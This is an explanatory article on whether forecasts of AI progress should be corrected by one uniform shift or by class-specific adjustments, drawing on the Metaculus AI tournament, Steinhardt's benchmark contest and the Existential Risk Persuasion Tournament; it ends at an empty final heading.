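# Uniform versus domain-specific adjustment of AI forecasts

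## What it means to adjust an AI forecast

Forecasters predict many things about artificial intelligence (AI), such as the best system's score on an exam by a given date, the revenue of AI companies, the year in which driverless taxis will run in a city, and AI's effect on a country's output. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare it with the prediction. Adjusting an AI forecast means changing a new prediction by an amount learned from those comparisons. If earlier forecasts of exam scores were ten points too low, a forecaster might add ten points to the next one.

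Past AI forecasts have missed in both directions, so it is hard to settle even which way to adjust them. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, an exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Forecasts about physical machines tended to be too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026), a roboticist known as a sceptic, graded the dated predictions he had published in 2018 about self-driving cars, robots and other technologies, and found that even he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. A uniform shift toward faster progress, large enough to correct the MMLU forecast, would have moved Brooks's dates earlier and made them less accurate.

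### Signed errors

A resolved question is a forecasting question whose outcome is known, so the forecast can be scored. Some of the most important questions have not resolved. Nobody can check a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) against an outcome, because AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

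For a resolved question, the signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, with the sign chosen so that a positive error means AI went further or faster than forecast. A positive error means the forecast was too low, and a negative error means it was too high. The MMLU forecast has a signed error of +10.4 points. For dates, the sign is reversed because an earlier arrival means faster progress. If a milestone forecast for 2030 arrives in 2027, the error is +3 years, and the forecast counts as too low even though the date was too late. The sign is also reversed for test measures on which a lower number means faster progress, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Open Philanthropy (2023) did this when it analysed a forecasting tournament on AI.

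On a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a probability and the outcome counts as 1 or 0. A survey at the start of 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance and it happened, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the signed error (outcome minus forecast) is +0.7. One such error proves very little, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Only the average error over many questions can show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

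Signed errors also come in different units. In the same survey, the median forecast of three AI companies' combined yearly revenue was $14.4 billion too low, and the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Those two errors can't be averaged, so comparing errors across kinds of question needs a measure without units.

### Where the outcome fell

Many forecasters publish a distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of outcomes, instead of a single number. For example, a bell-shaped forecast for an exam score might have a median of 60%, with a one-in-ten chance of a score below 50% and a one-in-ten chance of a score above 70%.

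The position of an outcome in a forecast distribution is the total probability that the forecaster placed at or below it, a number from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT. A real score of 60% has position 0.5, because half the probability lay below it. A score of 50% has position 0.1, 70% has 0.9, and about 73% has 0.95. The same method works for forecasts in dollars or months, provided that the same end of the scale (here, the upper end) always stands for faster progress.

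One might expect a good forecaster's outcomes to cluster near 0.5. In fact they spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the distribution is right, the outcome falls below its 10th percentile one time in ten, between the 10th and the 20th another one time in ten, and so on up the scale, so each tenth of the scale collects a tenth of the outcomes. In symbols, let $F$ be the forecast's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability at or below any value, let $Y$ be the outcome and let $p$ be any number between 0 and 1. If $Y$ really follows $F$, and $F$ rises without jumps, then

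$$P(F(Y)\le p)=P(Y\le F^{-1}(p))=F(F^{-1}(p))=p,$$

which is the definition of an even spread. Outcomes that crowd round 0.5 mean that the forecaster claimed too little knowledge and made the intervals too wide.

### Bias and spread

Two faults can spoil the even pattern. One is bias, which means that the errors tend to go in one direction, and a forecaster corrects it by shifting the whole distribution. The other is too little spread, which means that the forecaster's intervals are too narrow, so outcomes land outside them too often on both sides. Widening the distribution corrects this.

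A histogram of many positions helps to separate the two. Bias usually produces a slope, intervals that are too narrow produce a U shape, and intervals that are too wide produce a hump. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to a scoring package, and *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, both interpret the shapes this way. The variance of the positions provides a numerical check. Positions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, about 0.083. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) defines a forecast as underdispersed (too narrow) when the variance of its positions exceeds that figure and as overdispersed (too wide) when it is lower.

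With only one or two misses, it is hard to tell whether forecasts were too narrow or centred in the wrong place. One of the 2021 forecasters wrote in the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, a review of that round, that the forecasting site had capped the width of distributions. The forecaster gave a 40% chance that, without the cap, the MMLU result would have landed inside their 90% interval. They were 90% sure that the result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would still have been above their 95th percentile, at 50.3%. So the MMLU miss may have been partly due to too narrow a distribution, while the MATH forecast was probably also centred too low.

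### The two rules

The dispute over how to use this record comes down to two rules:

- Uniform adjustment: apply the same correction to every AI forecast.
- Class-specific adjustment: correct each forecast by the average past error of its own class of question.

A question class is a group of questions that forecasters treat as sharing a typical error. When all the questions use the same unit, the uniform rule adds the average signed error of the whole record to each new forecast, and the class-specific rule adds the average for the question's class. For dates, adding a positive error means moving the date earlier. When the units differ, the adjustment has to shift percentiles instead. For example, a forecaster might treat the 70th percentile of every forecast as its new median.

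An invented record of four forecasts shows how much the rules can differ. Each forecast is a bell curve over the number of months until a milestone, with a standard deviation of nine months. Two milestones concern exams and two concern robots.

| Milestone | Forecast (months) | Actual (months) | Signed error | Position | Error after class-specific adjustment | Error if every date moves 12 months earlier |
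|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam A | 30 | 20 | +10 | 0.87 | −2 | −2 |
| Exam B | 36 | 22 | +14 | 0.94 | +2 | +2 |
| Robot C | 24 | 33 | −9 | 0.16 | +3 | −21 |
| Robot D | 30 | 45 | −15 | 0.05 | −3 | −27 |

The four signed errors sum to zero, so the uniform rule makes no correction and the forecasts still miss by 12 months on average. The class-specific rule moves the exam dates 12 months earlier and the robot dates 12 months later, which cuts the average miss to two and a half months. Someone who knew only the exam results and applied their correction to everything would improve the exam dates but worsen the robot dates, and the average miss would be 13 months, worse than with no adjustment.

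The example makes the class-specific rule look better than it should, because the table tests the rule on the same four questions used to calculate its corrections. An average error from only two questions could easily give the wrong correction for new ones. To reduce this risk, partial pooling uses a compromise that moves each class's average error toward the average of all classes, and moves it further the less data the class has.

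The positions in the table could mislead a forecaster into widening every distribution. Their average is 0.50, so there is no sign of bias, but their variance is about 0.16, almost twice 1/12, which usually means the intervals are too narrow. Increasing the standard deviation from nine months to about twelve would make the intervals wide enough for the errors, but each would still be centred in the wrong place. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warned weather forecasters that a U shape can also come from conditional bias, meaning errors that lean one way in some circumstances and the other way in others.

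Forecasts with opposite errors can combine to produce a nearly flat histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated an example of Hamill's in which a master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student always sets the centre half a standard deviation too high, another sets it half a standard deviation too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the distribution 30% too wide. The two biased students' forecasts together produce a U-shaped histogram, and the third student's produce a hump-shaped one. These shapes cancelled, so the histogram of all 10,000 forecasts was nearly flat, although no student ever gave a correct forecast.

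Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, proposed sorting forecasts into groups and checking for an even spread within each group as well as overall. When he did this with temperature forecasts, the ones with the best expected scores were biased and had too little spread. Standard de-biasing would have shifted all the forecasts together, but he concluded that the correction had to depend on the group, which is an argument from meteorology for class-specific adjustment.

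Bröcker also insisted that a reliable forecaster's histogram will look uneven by chance when there are few forecasts, and this problem is much worse in AI forecasting than in meteorology. The average position of ten independent, unbiased forecasts will fall between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of cases, and that of forty forecasts between about 0.41 and 0.59. Dividing a small record into five classes can therefore produce five apparent biases by chance alone. AI questions are also often not independent, since one strong new model can beat the forecasts on several exams in the same week.

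Errors that cancel out overall do not prove that different kinds of question need different adjustments. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article on expert predictions, counted six AI milestones that experts had dated too early and six that they had dated too late, and the misses were small. Adjusting each kind of question separately helps only if experts tend to be too early on some kinds of question and too late on others.

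### Reasons to expect one error or several

The best argument for a uniform upward shift is that AI forecasts may share a single cause of error. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* makes a version of this case. It says that most of the future economic gains from AI should come from tasks that AI cannot do yet, so a forecaster who extrapolates from present systems will underestimate the pace, breadth and impact of progress, perhaps even after trying to allow for this. That error would affect forecasts of exam scores, revenue and jobs alike. The robot forecasts that were too early are evidence against a general rule of underestimation, unless they were not extrapolated from present systems.

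A uniform rule also gives an adjustment for classes of questions with no track record, such as AGI. But that adjustment comes from other domains, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration in one domain does not guarantee it in another. They are referring to forecasters who do well on short, well-specified questions, such as exam scores, and badly on long, vague ones.

Errors depend on the forecasters as well as the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in a contest on AI test scores for 2023, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters underestimated progress and experts underestimated it even more. A correction based on the experts' errors would have been too big for the forecasters. Forecasters also read their own track records, so they may already have corrected an error by the time someone else adjusts for it.

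### The kinds of question at issue

Test scores come from a fixed set of problems and usually run from 0 to 100%. Companies can work directly on raising them, and scores can jump. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score went from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024. When scores can't exceed 100%, a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but as much as 88 points too high.

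Revenue and use have no such ceiling and tend to grow by multiples, so a forecaster who expects them to triple will be far off if they grow fivefold. They also depend on what customers decide to buy. Physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, have to work in streets and homes, and building them takes factories and infrastructure that no software release can supply. Economy-wide effects on productivity, employment and growth come later still, after firms have reorganised their work. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains.

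Autonomous work by AI agents, systems that carry out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one, is harder to classify. Researchers often measure it by time horizon, the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. They measure it under test conditions, like an exam score, but they want to learn how much paid work a system could do, so a forecaster could plausibly borrow a correction from test scores or from economic effects.

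How a forecaster groups domains can determine whether they raise or lower a forecast. A forecaster with only two classes, "tests" and "the real world", would group revenue with robots and lower the revenue forecast. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast of AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

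## The Metaculus AI tournament, where opposite errors cancelled out

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of a future event into a single prediction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. The resulting tournament asked one pool of forecasters four kinds of question within a few months, so any differences in error between the kinds are unlikely to be due to different people or dates.

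### How the tournament worked

Metaculus collected forecasts from December 2020 to mid-April 2021 in three overlapping rounds of about 30 questions each. The questions asked about the state of AI roughly 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Anyone could register, and about 25 to 100 people forecast each question. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, with $43,500 for accurate forecasts and $6,500 for essays. Entrants had to answer every question in a round to qualify for its prizes, so nobody could win by answering only the easy ones.

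The incentives may have been weaker on the longest questions. Metaculus offered prizes for the 24-month round, but the organisers told entrants in the *Forecasting AI Progress Discussion* that questions running past about mid-February 2022 would not count toward their performance.

A second forecasting company, Hypermind, ran the same questions in parallel. Open Philanthropy's contract with Hypermind named four themes, which match the four categories in the later analysis:

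- Test scores, such as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a set of images that a system has to label.
- Computing power, such as the speed of the top supercomputers or the performance that a dollar buys in a graphics card.
- Counts of papers, such as the number of preprints on reinforcement learning in a given period.
- Economic indicators, such as the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

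The funder set these themes in advance, so nobody could have chosen the categories to fit the errors. An analyst who sorts questions after seeing the results can nearly always find groups that differ.

### The test for bias

Prieto (2023) analysed the tournament's results for Open Philanthropy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The full set had horizons from six months to more than six years, but the resolved questions reached only about two years ahead. For each resolved question, Prieto used the "Metaculus prediction" from when it closed, which gives more weight to people with good track records and pushes the combined forecast toward greater confidence.

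He then found where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, measured so that a position above 0.5 always means the forecast was too low. Prieto used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the 69 positions were evenly spread. The test finds the largest gap between the cumulative share of positions observed and the share an even spread would give. In his question-by-question results, that gap is about 0.13. With 69 questions, it would have to reach about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test found no evidence of bias.

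The categories looked very different from each other. The averages and intervals below come from the same question-by-question results.

| Category | Resolved questions | Average position | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 32 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.74 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.54 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
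| All questions | 69 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

Forecasts of test scores were too low, and forecasts of computing power and paper counts were too high. Economic forecasts were also somewhat too high, but their interval includes 0.5, so chance could explain the error.

Prieto checked in two ways whether test scores really differed from the other categories. The interval for test scores doesn't overlap with those for computing power or paper counts, but it overlaps with the interval for economic indicators by two percentage points. He also fitted a regression, which estimated that all three categories were lower than test scores, with p-values under 0.01. The checks disagree slightly about economic indicators because comparing intervals is cruder. Two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

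A uniform rule fitted to this record would have left the forecasts unchanged, because the pooled test showed no error to correct. A rule based only on the pooled average of 0.44 would have shifted them slightly toward slower progress, making the test-score forecasts worse.

The pooled result also depended on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to write. The test-score errors offset only about half of the errors in the other direction. With twice as many test-score questions at the same average position, the pooled average would have been almost exactly 0.50. If each category had counted equally, it would have been 0.37, and the uniform rule would have lowered every forecast. Because the correction depends this much on the mix of questions, it doesn't reflect a general habit of AI forecasters.

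### How large the misses were

An outcome's percentile doesn't show how far off the forecast was in ordinary units, and the categories differ there too. None of the test-score forecasts that were too low missed by more than about 8% of the forecast. The largest of these misses was for PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every part of an image, where the median forecast for February 2023 was 63.6 and the best score was 68.9. For COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the median for June 2021 was 57.4 and the outcome was 58.7. The outcome was only 1.3 points higher but landed at the 97th percentile, because forecasters expected almost no change and left little probability for a new record. According to Prieto's notes, a paper that beat the record came out about a month after the question closed, and the jump doesn't look surprising against the trend of earlier years.

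Errors like this happen partly because the forecast range is too narrow. Raising the median by a point or two would have helped, but so would widening the range to allow for the chance that someone might publish a better system within four months. In a discussion of its own review of its AI questions, Metaculus acknowledged that its crowd had been overconfident on the worst-scoring numerical questions, and that pushing the combined forecast toward greater confidence had made this worse.

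The forecasts that were too high missed by much more. The worst was for graphics cards, where the median forecast for January 2022 was 68.8 benchmark points per dollar, almost three times the outcome of 23.2. Forecasters expected Alphabet's market value to be $1.84 trillion in February 2023, and it was $1.05 trillion. They expected 21,083 preprints on natural language processing over the two years to February 2023, and researchers posted 17,199.

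Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest surprises. He blamed the graphics-card miss on a price spike, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. He blamed the Alphabet miss partly on the 2022 stock-market slump. He thought the forecasts of paper counts were too high because forecasters had bet on exponential growth continuing. Only the last explanation describes a forecasting habit that is likely to recur.

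He also wrote that when a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. His question-by-question results don't support this, because 14 outcomes fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th. Fourteen is still twice the seven expected if outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles.

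Three of the 14 are artefacts. On two questions about Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game used to test AI systems, the outcome fell exactly at the bottom of the range Metaculus allowed, and a question on writing database queries had a similar problem. Forecasters had put a lot of probability at that edge, and their accuracy scores on the video game were among the best in the tournament. The position still came out as zero, as if they had been far too optimistic, because this measure works properly only when a distribution has no spikes. Without these three questions, the average position for test scores rises from 0.63 to 0.69, which slightly strengthens the evidence that these forecasts were too low.

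### Earlier records on the same site

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Most of that evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of these would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the probability of a result that low was about 2.5%, but one slow period in AI research could have affected many of them together.

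The same analysis included 16 numerical questions. Eight outcomes fell on the faster side and eight on the slower, and only two of the 16 landed in the middle half of the forecast distribution. Here too the errors cancelled on average, although most of the individual forecasts were poor.

The smaller set dates from late 2019 and early 2020, when Metaculus asked a group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts about AI. Of the 34 questions that resolved, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 were numerical. Prieto found no bias in either type and considered the set too small to break down by category.

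This group was also more accurate on its numerical questions. Its average log score, which measures how much better a forecast did than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, was 1.77, against 0.70 in the tournament. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, objected to the comparison with the site average, because many tournament questions closed more than a year before their outcomes, which is unusual for the site. The scores alone don't show whether the gap between the two AI sets came from easier questions or better forecasters.

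AI forecasts showed no overall bias in the tournament or the small set, and a weak tendency to expect too much in the analysis of 2021. None of these results supports a uniform upward shift. Only the tournament had enough numerical questions to compare categories.

### Whether four categories can carry a rule

Prieto read the category results as consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and real-world effects lag behind, but he gave reasons to doubt this interpretation. Some of the categories have little to do with AI progress. Several questions relied on a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips used to train AI. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. He also noted that nobody had thoroughly vetted his results.

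Prieto's last doubt was about timing. Most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and he felt that AI had changed qualitatively since then. The forecasts were made even earlier. The last round closed in April 2021, before most of the public had used a language model.

The economic category may be the least safe to reuse. None of its ten questions was about AI companies' revenue. Three were about software's share of the US economy, and others covered share prices, the weight of technology companies in a stock index, and chip production. A forecaster who concluded from this record that economic forecasts run slightly too high would have lowered the later survey's AI revenue forecasts, which were already far too low.

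The number of questions also overstates the evidence. The 32 test-score questions cover only 13 measures, because the organisers asked about the same test at several dates, and sometimes the same record settled two questions. Prieto's checks treat all 32 as independent. Averaging the positions within each measure first leaves the test-score average at 0.62 but widens its 95% interval to between 0.45 and 0.79, which includes 0.5, the value for no bias. The interval for computing power, with five measures, also widens to include 0.5. Only the interval for paper counts, with six research fields, still excludes it. The categories probably did differ, but the sizes of the corrections are much less certain than the first table suggests.

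A harsher test is to split the tournament by date, take class-specific corrections from the questions that came due by January 2022, and apply them to the forecasts that came due between late 2022 and February 2023. The table gives the average position in each period, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Category | Due by January 2022 | Due late 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 0.71 (21) | 0.47 (11) |
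| Economic indicators | 0.50 (7) | 0.08 (3) |
| Computing power | 0.16 (6) | 0.37 (4) |
| Paper counts | 0.27 (12) | 0.13 (5) |
| All questions | 0.49 (46) | 0.33 (23) |

The domain-specific corrections would have helped only on paper counts, where the early questions indicated the right direction for the correction. For test scores, a forecaster relying on the early questions would have treated roughly the 71st percentile as the new median, but the later outcomes fell on average near the 47th. Excluding questions whose outcomes sat at the edge of the range raises the later average to the 58th percentile, so the correction would still have overshot. For computing power, it would have overshot in the other direction. For economic indicators, the early questions, which came before the stock-market slump, gave no reason for any correction. The uniform rule would have made no change in any category,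 and its forecasts would have stayed too high overall.

This is a rough test, because some of the later averages rest on only three to five questions. The later questions also had longer horizons, so a test-score bias that occurs mainly in short-horizon forecasts would produce the same pattern. Prieto found that accuracy didn't change with the horizon, but he measured the size of the errors, not their direction. If the direction does depend on the horizon, "test scores" is too broad a class for a single correction, and a forecaster would need to know a question's horizon before choosing how to adjust the forecast.

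Metaculus was similarly cautious in its 2023 review of 152 AI questions, calling the best reference class for judging a track record "still an open question". Its AI categories ranged from technical capabilities to company strategy and export bans, and it warned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy in any one.

Forecasters may also have changed their habits once they saw the results. When Mühlbacher asked whether the test-score bias was real or a statistical artefact, Prieto gave an 80% chance that Metaculus had truly underestimated progress on tests so far. He didn't assume this would continue, because he expected forecasters to have learned from it, as he had. Metaculus then opened a question on where future test results would fall in its forecast distributions, and Mühlbacher suggested that anyone who expected forecasters to overreact to Prieto's analysis should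 predict a mean below 0.5.

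## Forecasts of 2021 and 2022 on AI test scores and climate technology

Prieto expected forecasters to learn from their misses on AI tests. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already started checking whether they do. He collected forecasts of scores on the same tests several years ahead, then collected new forecasts after the first results came in.

### The first round of Steinhardt's contest

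In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, the company that had run the Metaculus questions in parallel. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The tests were MATH, MMLU, one on recognising actions in video, and one on classifying images altered to fool the system.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Signed error (points) |
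|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Adding the average error of +11.6 points to all four forecasts would have improved the MATH and MMLU forecasts and made the other two worse, so "test scores" may already have been too broad a class for a single adjustment in 2022.

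The MATH error also depended on timing, because Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7% at the deadline, and the forecast would have counted as almost six points too high.

Forecasters had some reason to expect little progress on MATH. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who built the test had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they thought substantial progress would take better methods. Google then combined several such methods in its Minerva model. It trained Minerva on more mathematical text, prompted it to write out its steps, and took the most common of many answers to each problem. This last step alone added almost 17 points.

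The prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each test, spread over four years, so low pay could also explain the poor forecasts. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could draw any distribution, and the score that Google reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

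### Whether to adjust upward after a large miss

In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the June 2023 scores himself and published his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. For MATH, he first listed possible improvements to Minerva and estimated that they would add about 21 points if a large organisation pursued them, which gave 71%. He then made a second estimate from the trend in the record score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% at the same pace. Progress on other tests had often slowed after a first big jump, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of that pace, which also gave 71%.

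He listed as a consideration that he had underestimated progress before and "should potentially adjust upwards". He raised his median from 71% to 73% only after seeing that the Metaculus crowd's was 74%. The score in June 2023 was 69.6%, so even that small increase made the forecast slightly worse. Adding the previous year's full error to 71% would have given an impossible score of over 100%.

The table compares his forecasts with two versions of the trend and with Hypermind's medians at the time. Signed errors are in brackets.

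| Forecast from July 2022 for June 2023 | MATH (outcome 69.6%) | MMLU (outcome 86.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend at full pace | 85.1% (−15.5) | 89% (−2.6) |
| Trend with a slowdown | 71% (−1.4) | 85% (+1.4) |
| Steinhardt | 73% (−3.4) | 82% (+4.4) |
| Hypermind | 64.1% (+5.5) | 72.5% (+13.9) |

The slowed trend did best on both tests, but it relied heavily on expert judgment. Steinhardt slowed the trend to 60% of its old pace for MATH and 75% for MMLU. He also started the MMLU trend at 74.2%, the score he calculated for a hypothetical model combining the strengths of two existing ones. Starting from the actual record of 67.5%, the same slowed trend would have reached only about 78%, eight points too low.

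After the results came in, Steinhardt (2023) checked his reasons one by one in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* rather than proposing a fixed correction. He found that he had identified most of the sources of progress on MATH, but had forgotten that larger models also train on more data and that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. He concluded that experts can forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives.

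Steinhardt also changed his mind about who had done worst. In 2022 he thought, based on informal conversations, that AI experts underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters. In 2023 he compared recorded forecasts and ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by AI experts, superforecasters from another tournament, and Hypermind. Sarma and colleagues take this to mean that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but nobody scored the same researchers twice. Steinhardt suspected that experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be right. His ranking also rests on only two tests. The superforecasters' tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its 2024 forecasts partly against newer Metaculus forecasts.

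The longer forecasts show how quickly a correction can go out of date. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected a MATH score of 52% by June 2025. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected 88% by the same date. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025, so the first forecast was too low by at least about 43 points and the second by at least about seven. A correction based on the 2021 forecasts would have been several times too large for the 2022 ones, although the change of crowd may explain part of the improvement.

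### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament in Steinhardt's ranking was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts. They forecast and debated in four stages, and were rewarded for accurate predictions and for arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

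By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, including the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

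| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' by much more. Some participants knew about Steinhardt's first round, and one cited its MATH result during the tournament as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". So at least some participants had already tried to correct for the earlier underestimate, but their correction was too small.

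The tournament also asked about climate technology, where forecasters overestimated progress instead of underestimating it. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

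The superforecasters' results are the more useful comparison because the same group answered both the AI and the climate questions, whereas the AI experts and the climate experts were probably mostly different people. If the superforecasters had simply been pessimistic about new technology, they would have expected hydrogen to cost more than $7.50 and carbon-capture machines to remove less than 0.01 million tonnes.

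This result weakens one argument for a uniform upward shift, but it doesn't show that AI questions need several different corrections, because hydrogen and carbon capture aren't AI. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require companies to build plants and equipment, so forecasters may expect too much of technologies that need construction and too little of software. If so, they would also expect too much of robots. Two climate questions are too few to establish this pattern.

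Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both topics, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups had nearly identical accuracy. Compared with the superforecasters' forecasts, the experts' would need a smaller adjustment toward faster progress on AI tests and a larger adjustment toward slower progress on climate technology.

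### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, although they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The institute gives two reasons. First, many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gives each of 20 such events a 5% chance loses a little accuracy on every one if none occurs, while the no-change rule loses nothing. That advantage would vanish if one of the events occurred, so a few quiet years make the rule look safer than it is. Second, other questions were about slow-moving quantities whose trends usually continued.

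Individuals also disagree with one another. If a forecaster's errors have an average $b$ and a variance $v$, the expected squared error is

$$E[e^2]=b^2+v.$$

Shifting every forecast by the right amount removes $b^2$ but leaves $v$. Combining many people's forecasts reduces the part of $v$ that comes from individual quirks. In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

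This suggests trying simpler fixes before applying any shift. A forecaster can take the median of many judgments, compare it with the trend, and look for a specific reason to depart from the trend. A forecaster who replaces a judgment with a trend should not add the correction learned from human errors. People's forecasts may have been too low because they didn't believe the trend would continue, and adding their average error to the trend would correct for an error the trend doesn't have.

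But the institute's comparison pools all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and disease, and simple rules can do badly on AI tests. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH score in August 2021, the best result was the 6.9% published that March. Both rules would have predicted about 6.9% for June 2022, 43 points too low and worse than the forecasters' 12.7%. A year later, the full-pace trend was too high. Continued in a straight line, it would have reached 100% around the end of 2023, but the best score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%.

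Whether to shift a forecast or extend a trend depends partly on how long people have been working on a test. A new test has no trend to extend, so a wide distribution that gives a meaningful probability to a sudden jump is a better forecast than a shifted point estimate. Once a test has a year or two of results, a trend that slows as scores near the maximum is a reasonable starting point. There is little evidence for either claim, because the MATH and MMLU forecasts cover only one generation of models.

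### Four related surprises

The four AI outcomes in the tournament are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same advances in language models raised several of the scores, and two of the four are mathematics tests. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000. If they always rose together, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, Olympiad gold, at about one in 43. A one-in-43 surprise still suggests that the forecasts were too low, but a forecaster can't work out from it how far to adjust the next one.

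The participants' forecasts of spending point to a possible shared cause of their errors on AI tests. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters expected spending on AI training runs to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91.4%. Spending would double every seven to eleven years at the superforecasters' rates and every one to two and a half years at Epoch's. Both groups of participants also expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that one would probably exceed $1 billion by 2025. Someone who expects little growth in spending will also expect little progress on every test where larger models score higher. A shared cause of this kind would justify one correction for all those tests, but not for carbon capture.

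The forecasts also come from one group of participants, who debated with one another for months and may have copied each other's mistakes. They made all their forecasts just before companies and investors began to pay much more attention to language models. The institute has since started a panel that forecasts AI progress repeatedly, which can show whether the error persists.

### What the 2030 questions could show

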